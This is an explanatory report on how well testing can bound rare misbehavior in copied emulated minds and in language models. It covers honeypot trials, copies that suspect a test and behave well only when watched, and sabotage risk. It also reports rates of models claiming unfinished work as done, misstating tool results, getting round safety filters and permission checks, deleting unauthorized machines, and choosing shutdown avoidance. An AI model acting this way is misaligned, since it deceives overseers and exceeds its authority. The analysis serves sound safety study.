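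Hiring tests can also measure variability. A situational judgment test describes a work situation and asks the candidate to choose a response. In an example from Lievens and Schäpers (2020), *Situational Judgment Tests*, a presentation is due the next day, and the candidate can stay late to finish it or enjoy the evening and improvise. Employers normally average the answers, but they could also calculate how much a candidate's diligence varies between situations. Everyone gets the same situations, so nobody looks steady just because they have a quiet job.

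Lievens, Lang and colleagues (2018) tried this in three studies, reported in *The predictive power of people's intraindividual variability across situations*. In the first, 235 psychology students took a test of sociability and dutifulness. The spread of each student's answers helped predict how teammates rated their work on group projects, even after accounting for average scores. In the second study, two years later, the spread also predicted how much the students' self-rated states varied over ten weekdays. That partly answers an objection from Lezotte et al., who point out that a test lasting an hour or half a day misses variability that unfolds over days and weeks.

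The more variable people performed better, which is awkward for an employer who wants steadiness. Variability added to what the averages predicted but did not replace them, so Lievens put it too strongly in telling Jones, who wrote about the research for Singapore Management University, that flexibility "trumps" consistency for predicting future performance. In the third study, of 126 finance employees, supervisors rated performance at about the same time as the test, so that study didn't test whether variability predicts future performance. Abrahams, Vergauwe and De Fruyt (2023) say in *Within-person personality variability in the work context* that the wider research on whether variability helps or harms performance is inconsistent. Their own results suggest that the answer depends on a person's trait level.

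Part of the confusion may come from mixing up random carelessness with the habit of working harder when a task demands it. Among the managers studied by Beckmann and colleagues, those whose conscientiousness at work varied more overall also tended to have more of that habit (r = 0.43). An employer who chose the candidate whose conscientiousness varied least would therefore tend to reject people who save their effort for when it matters. It would do better to estimate how each candidate responds to different tasks and choose someone who varies little once those responses are accounted for. The employer decides which tasks the copies get, so it can plan for variation that follows the task.

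None of this would reveal a state that someone enters for one day in 40 years, and a hiring test is as likely as a diary to miss it.

### People on their best behavior

Candidates also behave differently when they know someone is assessing them. Work psychologists distinguish maximum performance, what people can do when they try their hardest, from typical performance, what they do day to day. Klehe and Anderson, in *Working Hard and Working Smart*, had 138 people search for information on the internet under both conditions. Participants put in significantly more effort in the maximum-performance condition.

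*The Relationship Between Typical and Maximum Performance* (2012), a meta-analysis, reports a correlation of 0.42 between typical and maximum performance. People who perform two standard deviations above the mean when trying hard would therefore average only about 0.84 standard deviations above it on an ordinary day. Mental ability and openness were more closely related to maximum performance than to typical performance, so a demanding selection day may favor clever people over dependable ones.

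Changing the question in a situational judgment test helps a little. According to Lievens and Schäpers, scores are more closely related to mental ability when the test asks what candidates *should* do, and to personality when it asks what they *would* do. However, candidates can more easily flatter themselves when asked what they would do.

The economist Bryan Caplan, in a 2016 blog post replying to Hanson, suggests a much harsher test. An employer would first run a few dozen copies whose survival depended on doing well, to find out how much they could achieve. It would then threaten all the other copies with terrible pain if they fell short. Because the test would measure maximum performance, it would be poor evidence of what the copies would do if the threat came to seem remote. The threat would also give them a reason to turn on the employer.

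### The same trial, millions of times

An emulation can be tested without knowing it. An employer could start a copy of Ana on what looks like an ordinary Tuesday, arrange for her supervisor to be away, and leave the password to the backups on her screen. If she ignores it, the employer could delete that copy and repeat the trial with another that has no memory of it. An employer could perhaps test a human worker this way only once before people heard about it.

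Shulman proposes staging situations like this, testing the emulation's psychology exhaustively, and inspecting its software directly. Copies of one saved state start with the same motives and loyalties, so what an employer learns from the test copies should apply to the working ones, at least at first. Shulman expects these methods to give a clear picture of the working copies' loyalties.

Even if a mind ran for 3 million test hours without a failure, its failure rate could still be as high as one per million hours, the 95% upper limit given by the rule of three. At that rate, a million copies would average 40 failures in a 40-hour week.

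| Test hours without a failure | Time for a million copies to run them | Upper limit on the hourly rate | Failures the limit allows in a working week |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 million | 3 hours | 1 in a million | 40 |
| 120 million | 3 working weeks | 1 in 40 million | 1 |
| 2.4 billion | 60 working weeks | 1 in 800 million | 0.05 |

To bring the limit down to one failure, the employer must test for about three times as many hours as the copies will work. That might be worthwhile for a one-week deployment, but the same assurance for a ten-year deployment would take 30 years of the whole workforce's time. Even the 3 million hours in the top row would cost $120 billion at first, at the $40,000 an hour that today's chips would cost.

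The limit is also too optimistic if the employer tests many templates and keeps the ones that pass. Suppose 1,000 candidates all have a true failure rate of one in a million per hour, and copies of each run for a total of 3 million hours. About 50 of the candidates (5%) will have no failures by luck. The employer should therefore retest the ones that pass and use only the second result.

Testing many copies doesn't make up for testing few situations. If the employer runs 10,000 copies through each of 300 different situations, it will know very well how Ana behaves in those 300. But the rule of three applies to situations too, so even if she passes all of them, as many as 1% of similar situations could still provoke her, and any one of those might provoke nearly every copy.

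The employer can partly overcome this by staging rare conditions. Suppose that a bereavement affects 1 copy in 10,000. If the employer tells 3,000 test copies that someone they love has died, and none of them commits sabotage, the chance of sabotage after such news is probably below 1 in 1,000. The chance that a copy is bereaved and then commits sabotage is therefore below 1 in 10 million. Establishing the same limit by testing copies at random would take 30 million copies. A diary study of a living person can't do this, because it can't repeat a bereavement thousands of times. Staging works only for causes that the employer has thought of.

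Inspecting the software might catch some of the others. The employer could record every simulated neuron, which no one can do with a living employee, but it would still have to work out which patterns of activity mean that a copy is planning sabotage. That would be hard if no copy had committed sabotage in testing, because the obvious method is to compare copies that did with copies that didn't. The employer could provoke some copies until they rebelled, but the neural activity of an enraged copy might be quite different from that of a copy that quietly decides its employer is doing wrong.

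### When a copy suspects a test

All these limits assume that the copies behave in tests as they would at work. Bradley and Saad (2025), in *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment*, explain why the copies might not. They imagine Emma, an emulation built from the brain scans of thousands of volunteers. Emma can work out that she is in a secure facility and behave well to get released, even if she doesn't share her makers' aims. Her makers therefore repeatedly trick her into thinking she has escaped and watch what she does. When she chooses badly, they erase her memory, adjust her and try again.

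Copies of Ana would have less information than a prisoner does, because none of them would remember an earlier test. But Ana would probably know before she was scanned that employers test copies, so every copy would know it too.

Her suspicion could be useful. Suppose each of the 3 million test hours includes a staged chance to delete the backups, while a real chance comes up in 1 working hour in 1,000. If the tests run in the same week as 40 million hours of work, the copies will get 3 million staged chances and 40,000 real ones. A copy that can't tell them apart should conclude that any chance it gets is about 99% likely to be a test, so even one with a serious grievance might leave the backups alone.

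However, the tests would then measure how copies behave when they expect to be caught. A loyal copy and a cautious disloyal one would have the same clean record until the disloyal one became convinced that it had a real opportunity to act disloyally. For example, it might notice that a real client's emails contain a detail that staged ones always lack. A copy acting on conscience might also not care whether it is caught.

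Lapses are much less affected. A copy that becomes careless through boredom isn't planning anything, and if it doesn't suspect a test, it will probably be about as careless in a realistic test as at work. Testing should therefore give good estimates of how often lapses happen, and the employer could use them to choose better states and redesign the worst tasks.

### Would a loyal mind be a good worker?

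Shulman's plan assumes that an employer can get loyal minds without giving up much else. In his reply on Overcoming Bias, Hanson doubts this. Genetic and cultural evolution have long favored people who fit well into loyal teams, so if people could be more loyal without losing something else, they probably already would be. Making minds still more loyal would therefore make them worse in some other way, perhaps by reducing their mental agility.

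This is a reasonable warning about altering minds, but it applies less to choosing among existing ones. If loyalty and ability were unrelated, about 1 person in 10,000 would be in the top 1% for both, or roughly 800,000 people worldwide. An employer needs only one of them, provided that person agrees to be scanned. Evolution also shaped people to be loyal to families and small groups, not to be the best possible employees for a company that runs a million copies. The drawback Hanson expects should appear mainly when an employer trains or edits copies beyond the range of loyalty found in ordinary people.

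A harder problem, also raised by Hanson, is that the values of parts of a large system may diverge as they adapt to different circumstances, and finding and removing the differences could take a lot of work. If an employer lets copies develop into 1,000 kinds of specialist, each kind will need its own tests. At 3 million hours per kind, testing would take 3 billion hours, or 75 weeks of the whole workforce's time, and the specialists would keep changing afterward.

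Caplan is less worried, because he expects people to choose emulations for docility, as farmers do with animals. He concludes that there is "little reason to fear organized rebellion". That seems plausible, since docile people are less likely to start a rebellion and an employer could reject any template whose copies ever tried. But even in a workforce that never rebels, four copies a week could still do something terrible on their own. Docility also carries a risk, since someone who finds it hard to refuse an employer may also find it hard to refuse an outsider who firmly asks for a password.

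In a comment on Caplan's post, Peter McCluskey questions whether employers could watch their copies closely enough. If emulations think much faster than people, an employer's daily check might come only once every three or four years of their experience. He compares their situation to that of sailors on the longest voyages of past centuries. The first emulations would probably run too slowly for this to matter. Later, an employer could have other fast emulations do the checking, but it would then have to trust those emulations.

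A very trustworthy person's record also gives little evidence of how even a perfect emulation of them would react to finding out it is a copy. People earn their reputations among friends, colleagues and courts, in a body they expect to keep. A copy might wake to learn that the scan killed the original, that a company controls everything it sees, and that a million others have its memories.

Testing is the right response, because the test copies would be in that situation themselves. An employer could find out within a day how thousands of them react to the news, but finding out how they feel about it after ten years would take longer, because a copy has to live through ten years of experience first. Small errors in how the emulation learns could also change its personality over weeks or months, and an hour-long test would miss these changes. Testing therefore gives much stronger grounds for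 trusting copies that work for a day than copies that work for a decade.

### The harm to the copies

If emulations are conscious, testing them like this would seriously wrong them. Three million one-hour tests would add up to about 340 years of experience, much of it in situations designed to tempt or upset them, and would end with 3 million deletions. Bradley and Saad list ten ways in which Emma's makers wrong her, including deception, surveillance, confinement, suffering and destruction. They argue that the method requires several of these, because a test works only if the copy doesn't know about it.

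Caplan answers that emulations wouldn't be conscious, so deleting one would be like shredding paper. Bradley and Saad reply that nobody can be confident enough of that. They think it's unreasonable, on current evidence, to put the chance below 1% that Emma's interests matter as much as a person's. Even at 1%, the 3 million deletions would be equivalent, in expectation, to 30,000 killings.

Shulman offers a different answer, drawing on the philosopher Derek Parfit. If psychological continuity is what matters in survival, then deleting a copy and starting another from the night before may be no worse than forgetting a night out. This argument is somewhat persuasive for a copy that spends a pleasant hour filing, but not for one that spends the hour believing its child has died, because the grief is real while it lasts, whether or not anyone remembers it.

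Another possible defense is that testing is the lesser evil, since an untested workforce could greatly harm other people. Bradley and Saad are skeptical, because people have often used such reasoning to excuse atrocities against outsiders. The employer also creates the danger by making the copies, and could avoid it by not making them.

Consent is perhaps the best reply. Bradley and Saad think it fails for Emma, because her makers would have to shape her mind before she could agree to anything. But Ana is an adult before anyone scans her, and she could agree to the tests in advance, including the deception, much as volunteers in some psychology experiments agree not to know the real purpose. However, volunteers can leave partway through. If the employer gave copies the same right, the copies would have a reason to look for signs of a test, and a clean record would be weaker evidence of how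 they behave at work.

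## What have language models shown about rare behavior across many runs?

Companies already run enormous numbers of copies of language models, which are programs trained on text that write their replies piece by piece. Every conversation with a given model starts from the same stored numbers, much as Shulman's copies would all start from one saved state, and many end after a short task. People send these models billions of queries a day. If acts that are rare in one run become routine across many runs, we should already see this in language models. An employer couldn't use their behavior to estimate how often Ana would delete the backups, because they weren't made by scanning a person.

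### Why two runs of one model differ

At each step, a language model calculates a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) it could write next, and the software draws one at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how often the software picks an unlikely token. At the lowest setting, it always picks the most likely one, so the same prompt should produce the same reply every time.

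Each new token joins the context, which is all the text the model is working from. One unlikely word near the start can therefore send the rest of a reply in a different direction, much as one extra spike made the two simulations of rat cortex diverge. An agent, which is a model that can also run programs and edit files, may do so hundreds of times in one job, and every result joins its context too. Contexts also vary because users ask for very different things.

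Because a language model produces its replies through random draws, researchers can calculate the probability of a particular reply directly from the model, even if they never see the model give it. No employer could do this for Ana's behavior. For example, a reply that needs ten draws in a row, each with a 1 in 10 chance, has a probability of 1 in 10 billion.

### How often deployed models fall short

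OpenAI published some of the most detailed rates in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026). The researchers used another model to grade replies from about 700,000 ChatGPT conversations that users had with GPT-5.4 over two weeks in March 2026. The table gives rates for the four behaviors closest to a worker's lapses, and includes GPT-5.2, an earlier model, for comparison.

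| Behavior | GPT-5.2, per 100,000 replies | GPT-5.4, per 100,000 replies | GPT-5.4, about one reply in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims to have finished a task without doing it | 256 | 259 | 390 |
| Misstates or invents the results of a tool | 65 | 207 | 480 |
| Asks for needless confirmation instead of doing the task | 45 | 18 | 5,700 |
| Claims to be working in the background when it isn't | 16 | 8 | 12,000 |

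Most users would rarely notice the behavior in the bottom row. But in a billion replies of this kind, GPT-5.4 would make the claim about 83,000 times and falsely report that it had finished work about 2.6 million times, so the scaling argument is correct for lapses.

The smallest rates depend heavily on the grader's accuracy. If it wrongly flagged 1 honest reply in 10,000, those errors alone would add 10 cases per 100,000, more than the total in the bottom row. The sample also left out business customers and OpenAI's coding product, where falsely reporting that work is finished could do more harm.

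The 20 behaviors OpenAI tracked do not include refusing a legitimate instruction. For acts against instructions, the closest figure comes from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1. Anthropic monitored its internal use of the model and found it working around safety filters or broken permission checks, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorized. In very rare cases, the model launched other agents with their permission checks switched off. All these acts together occurred in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions (a completion is one stretch of output). Anthropic reported the same upper limit for Claude Opus 5, where the acts included attempts to get around network restrictions.

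That limit allows up to 100 such acts in a million completions. If each of a million copied workers did the equivalent of ten completions an hour, the same limit would allow up to 40,000 such acts in a 40-hour week.

These acts don't look much like sabotage, though, because Anthropic found that they were aimed at finishing the user's task rather than at any goal of the model's own. The harm can still be serious. In one case at OpenAI, a user authorized GPT-5.6 Sol to delete three named virtual machines. When it couldn't find them, it picked three others without asking and shut down work that was running on them.

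Anthropic's monitoring of Mythos 5.1 found no overtly malicious acts and no sandbagging (deliberately performing below one's ability). By the rule of three, even 100 million completions without such an act would not rule out a rate as high as 30 per billion. Anthropic also found that the model was unusually good at completing covert side tasks undetected in tests, so a clean monitoring record is somewhat weaker evidence than it would be for a model that is easier to catch.

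Rates can also change quickly between versions. GPT-5.4 misreported tool results about three times as often as GPT-5.2 did, but asked for needless confirmation less than half as often. OpenAI found that in coding tasks, GPT-5.6 went beyond what users intended more often than GPT-5.5 did, though still rarely. It then found that GPT-6 Astra was significantly less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to take destructive or unauthorized actions.

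### Could anyone have predicted the rates?

Williams and colleagues tried to predict GPT-5.4's failure rates without looking at its real conversations. They took recorded conversations with an older model, cut each one off just after a user's message, had GPT-5.4 write the next reply, and counted the failures.

Across three model releases, most of the forecasts were within a factor of two to five of the true rate. For GPT-5.4, however, they were no more accurate overall than assuming that every rate would be the same as for the previous model. The largest error was a factor of 21, in forecasting how often a model would use the web browser as a calculator while appearing to have done a search. Williams and colleagues attribute most of the large errors to differences between their replay software and the real product, which they may be able to fix.

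The replays looked much less like tests than ordinary evaluations do. A detector built from GPT-5.2 classed about 5% of real conversations as tests and a similar share of replays, compared with at least 98.9% of transcripts from traditional evaluations. An employer worried that copies of Ana would recognize a staged trial could likewise record real working days and start fresh copies partway through them.

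Replaying doesn't help much with the rarest failures. A catastrophe that occurs once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a replay of a million. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, ran the same kind of test on 100,000 public conversations. By the rule of three, a failure needs a rate of about 0.003% to have a 95% chance of appearing at least once in a sample that size. The study's forecast errors were about 37 times as large for the six failures most closely tied to agents' work as for the rest. The conversations were mostly short chats from 2023 and 2024, so they contained little of the work in which agents fail. Anthropic also says that reliably finding the most concerning behaviors before release remains difficult.

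### Forecasting from near misses

Testers usually record only whether a model failed. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, measured how close it came. For each query they estimated the elicitation probability, which is the chance that a single reply to that query shows the behavior in question. If n queries have elicitation probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, the chance of at least one bad reply is

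1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − pₙ)

This is the formula for a million copies with a separate p for each situation. The separate values matter because the same expected number of failures can arise in different ways. Suppose users will send a million queries and the model will fail on about five. Every query might have a 5 in a million chance of causing a failure, or ten queries might each have a 1 in 2 chance and the others none. In the second case, a test of 1,000 random queries would have only a 1% chance of including any of the ten.

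Jones and colleagues found that the highest elicitation probabilities grow in a regular way as the number of queries increases. Let Q(n) be the level that only 1 query in n reaches. Their law, which they justify with extreme value theory, amounts to

−ln Q(n) = C × n^(−k)

They estimate C and k from the ten highest probabilities in a small test and extend the curve. Suppose the worst 1 query in 100 has a 1 in a million chance of producing the behavior, and the worst 1 in 1,000 has a 1 in 10,000 chance. These invented figures determine the law, which gives the other rows.

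| Number of queries | Highest elicitation probability to expect |
|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 460 |
| 100,000 | 1 in 60 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 15 |

A tester who tried each of the first 1,000 queries once would almost certainly see no failures. But among a million users, someone would send a query that produces a failure about one time in 15.

The first set of experiments tested misuse. The researchers generated up to 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, and measured how likely several Claude models from 2024 were to give harmful information. The second set tested something closer to defiance, using 100,000 system prompts, which are standing instructions that give a model a job and a personality. Under each prompt, Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered two-option questions in which one option meant gaining power, avoiding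 shutdown or copying itself elsewhere.

Jones and colleagues compared their law with a simpler method, which transforms the probabilities for all the queries, fits a bell curve to them, and estimates the tail from that curve. The table converts the average errors into the factor by which a forecast was typically wrong.

| What they forecast | Law fitted to the ten highest | Bell curve fitted to all |
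|---|---|---|
| Highest elicitation probability, misuse | 50 | 250 |
| Share of queries above a set probability, misuse | 6 to 7 | 2,000 to 11,000 |
| Chance of at least one harmful reply | 20 | 300 |
| Share of system prompts that lead to a misaligned choice | 11 | 13,000 |

The bell curve usually erred on the dangerous side, underestimating the highest probability in the misuse tests 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the law. An employer would make the same mistake by calculating Ana's worst hours from her standard deviation.

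A minority of very bad forecasts accounts for much of the typical 50-fold error. For the highest probability, 72% of the law's forecasts were within a factor of ten. That share was 86% when the researchers used 900 queries to forecast for 90,000.

The evidence has limits that matter for a workforce of copies. The forecasts extended at most about three orders of magnitude beyond the test. Going from one career to a week of work by a million copies requires nearly three, and going to a year of their work requires more than four. The test queries also came from the same source as the queries being predicted, but real users may change what they ask. Answers to two-option questions are also weak evidence of what a model would do with real access to a company's systems.

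### Stepping toward the worst replies

Extending a curve into the tail is risky, but researchers can sometimes sample progressively further into the tail instead. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) defines the tail probability as the chance that a prompt drawn at random from a specified source produces a reply whose severity score is at or beyond a threshold.

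The method starts with 1,000 random prompts and keeps the 10% that get the most severe replies. It then makes small random changes to those prompts, accepting a change only if the reply is still at least as severe as the cutoff for that 10%. This produces 1,000 fairly severe cases, and the method again keeps the worst 10%. It repeats these steps until enough replies pass the threshold, then multiplies the shares from each round together.

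For example, the small open model OLMo-3-7B wrote at least 479 tokens in reply to a tenth of the prompts. A tenth of those replies reached 992 tokens, and 38.5% of those reached the target of 20,000. The tail probability is therefore 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.385, or about 0.4%. The method saves more sampling when the behavior is rarer. It used 3,700 prompts to estimate a tail probability of about 1 in 3,000 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 on its high reasoning setting. Random sampling with that many prompts would have found about one case.

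Eshra and colleagues tested ten open models for two mundane behaviors, running on far too long and repeating the same phrases over and over. They tested GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 for length alone. Every model showed at least one of these behaviors. On prompts from one common source, the ten open models' chance of an overlong reply ranged from 0.13% to 100%. (The paper's text gives the low end as 0.39%, but its results include the lower figure.) In nearly every GPT-5.4 run that reached the length limit, hidden reasoning had used all the available length, so the user would have received nothing.

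The finding about "every model" is less alarming than it sounds, because the prompts were strings of about 40 tokens picked by a random process, with nothing to ensure that they made sense. Many people would also ramble if they had to respond to nonsense. Eshra and colleagues say that their figures don't estimate how often the behavior happens in real use. Changing the source of the prompts changed some estimates by up to a hundredfold, so a tail probability depends on both the model and its inputs. They also checked the method against plain sampling in only four cases, and don't claim that it is accurate for much rarer events.

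An employer could use the same procedure on emulations by taking the test copies that came closest to refusing an order, varying their situations slightly and repeating the test. The employer would need a way to score how close each copy came. If copies go from calm compliance to sabotage with nothing in between, the scores won't show which copies to vary next.

### Agents that leave the checking to others

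These rates describe models working alone, and a model can behave differently in a team. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared one agent with a team of nine on the same job. The team had one manager and eight programmers, all running on the same model. One job was to build a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program had to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 a patient. It could not meet both targets, so the agents had to choose between them.

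The teams left more sepsis patients untreated than single agents did. With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models tested, the share of cases caught was about 59 percentage points lower for teams. The gap was about 35 points for Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, but only 1 to 5 points for the other two models. A small gap on one task doesn't guarantee a small gap on another, since Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, 3 points, when the task was to build a news recommender that avoids misinformation.

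Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of this to diffusion of responsibility, which psychologists first studied in human bystanders who fail to help in an emergency. Agents in teams ran the finished program on real data less often, so they discovered fewer of its failures, and they were less likely to fix the ones they did discover. In the sepsis task, these three differences statistically accounted for 84% of the gap. For the recommender, the same differences consistently accounted for part of the gap in only one model.

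The teams had also been told to keep costs down, so their choices weren't plain disobedience. But a single agent with the same instructions usually chose differently. An employer who tested copies one at a time could therefore badly misjudge how they would work together.

Having agents review one another's work didn't reliably close the gap, and neither did telling every programmer that it was personally responsible for safety. This counts against the earlier scheme of having copies check each other in pairs, which already had the problem that copies may fail together. The best results came from making one agent responsible for the safety of the whole program, with authority to change anyone's work, and having the manager write down the safety requirements first.

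### What carries over to emulated people

As with language models, running more copies of a person makes a rare act more likely to occur at least once, simply by arithmetic. The risk is probably also concentrated in a few inputs, as it is for the models. Ana may have almost no chance of defying an order in most of her hours, while one particular order might lead half her copies to defy it. If so, her average rate of defiance over a career is a poor predictor of what a million copies will do in a week when that order arrives.

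Diffusion of responsibility may apply more strongly to emulated people than to language models, since the research on it began with people. Each copy of Ana would also know that her colleagues are as careful as she is, which gives her good reason to assume that one of them has already checked.

The rates of rare behavior found in language models don't carry over to emulated people. Training shaped the models' habits, and developers can train a new version when they dislike the results. An employer who dislikes Ana's habits can choose a different saved state or a different person, but can't retrain her in a comparable way. Developers can also lower a model's temperature so that it hardly ever writes an unlikely token, whereas the noise in an emulated brain may be part of what makes it work.

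Unless someone changes a language model or gives it notes from earlier sessions, its billionth conversation starts in the same condition as its first, with no fatigue or resentment carried over. Language models therefore already work much as Shulman proposed that copies should, yet in about one of every 390 replies they still report unfinished work as finished. This shows that fresh starts don't remove lapses that come from the task or from chance. The models can't show how a copy would behave after it had worked for a month and begun to hate the job.
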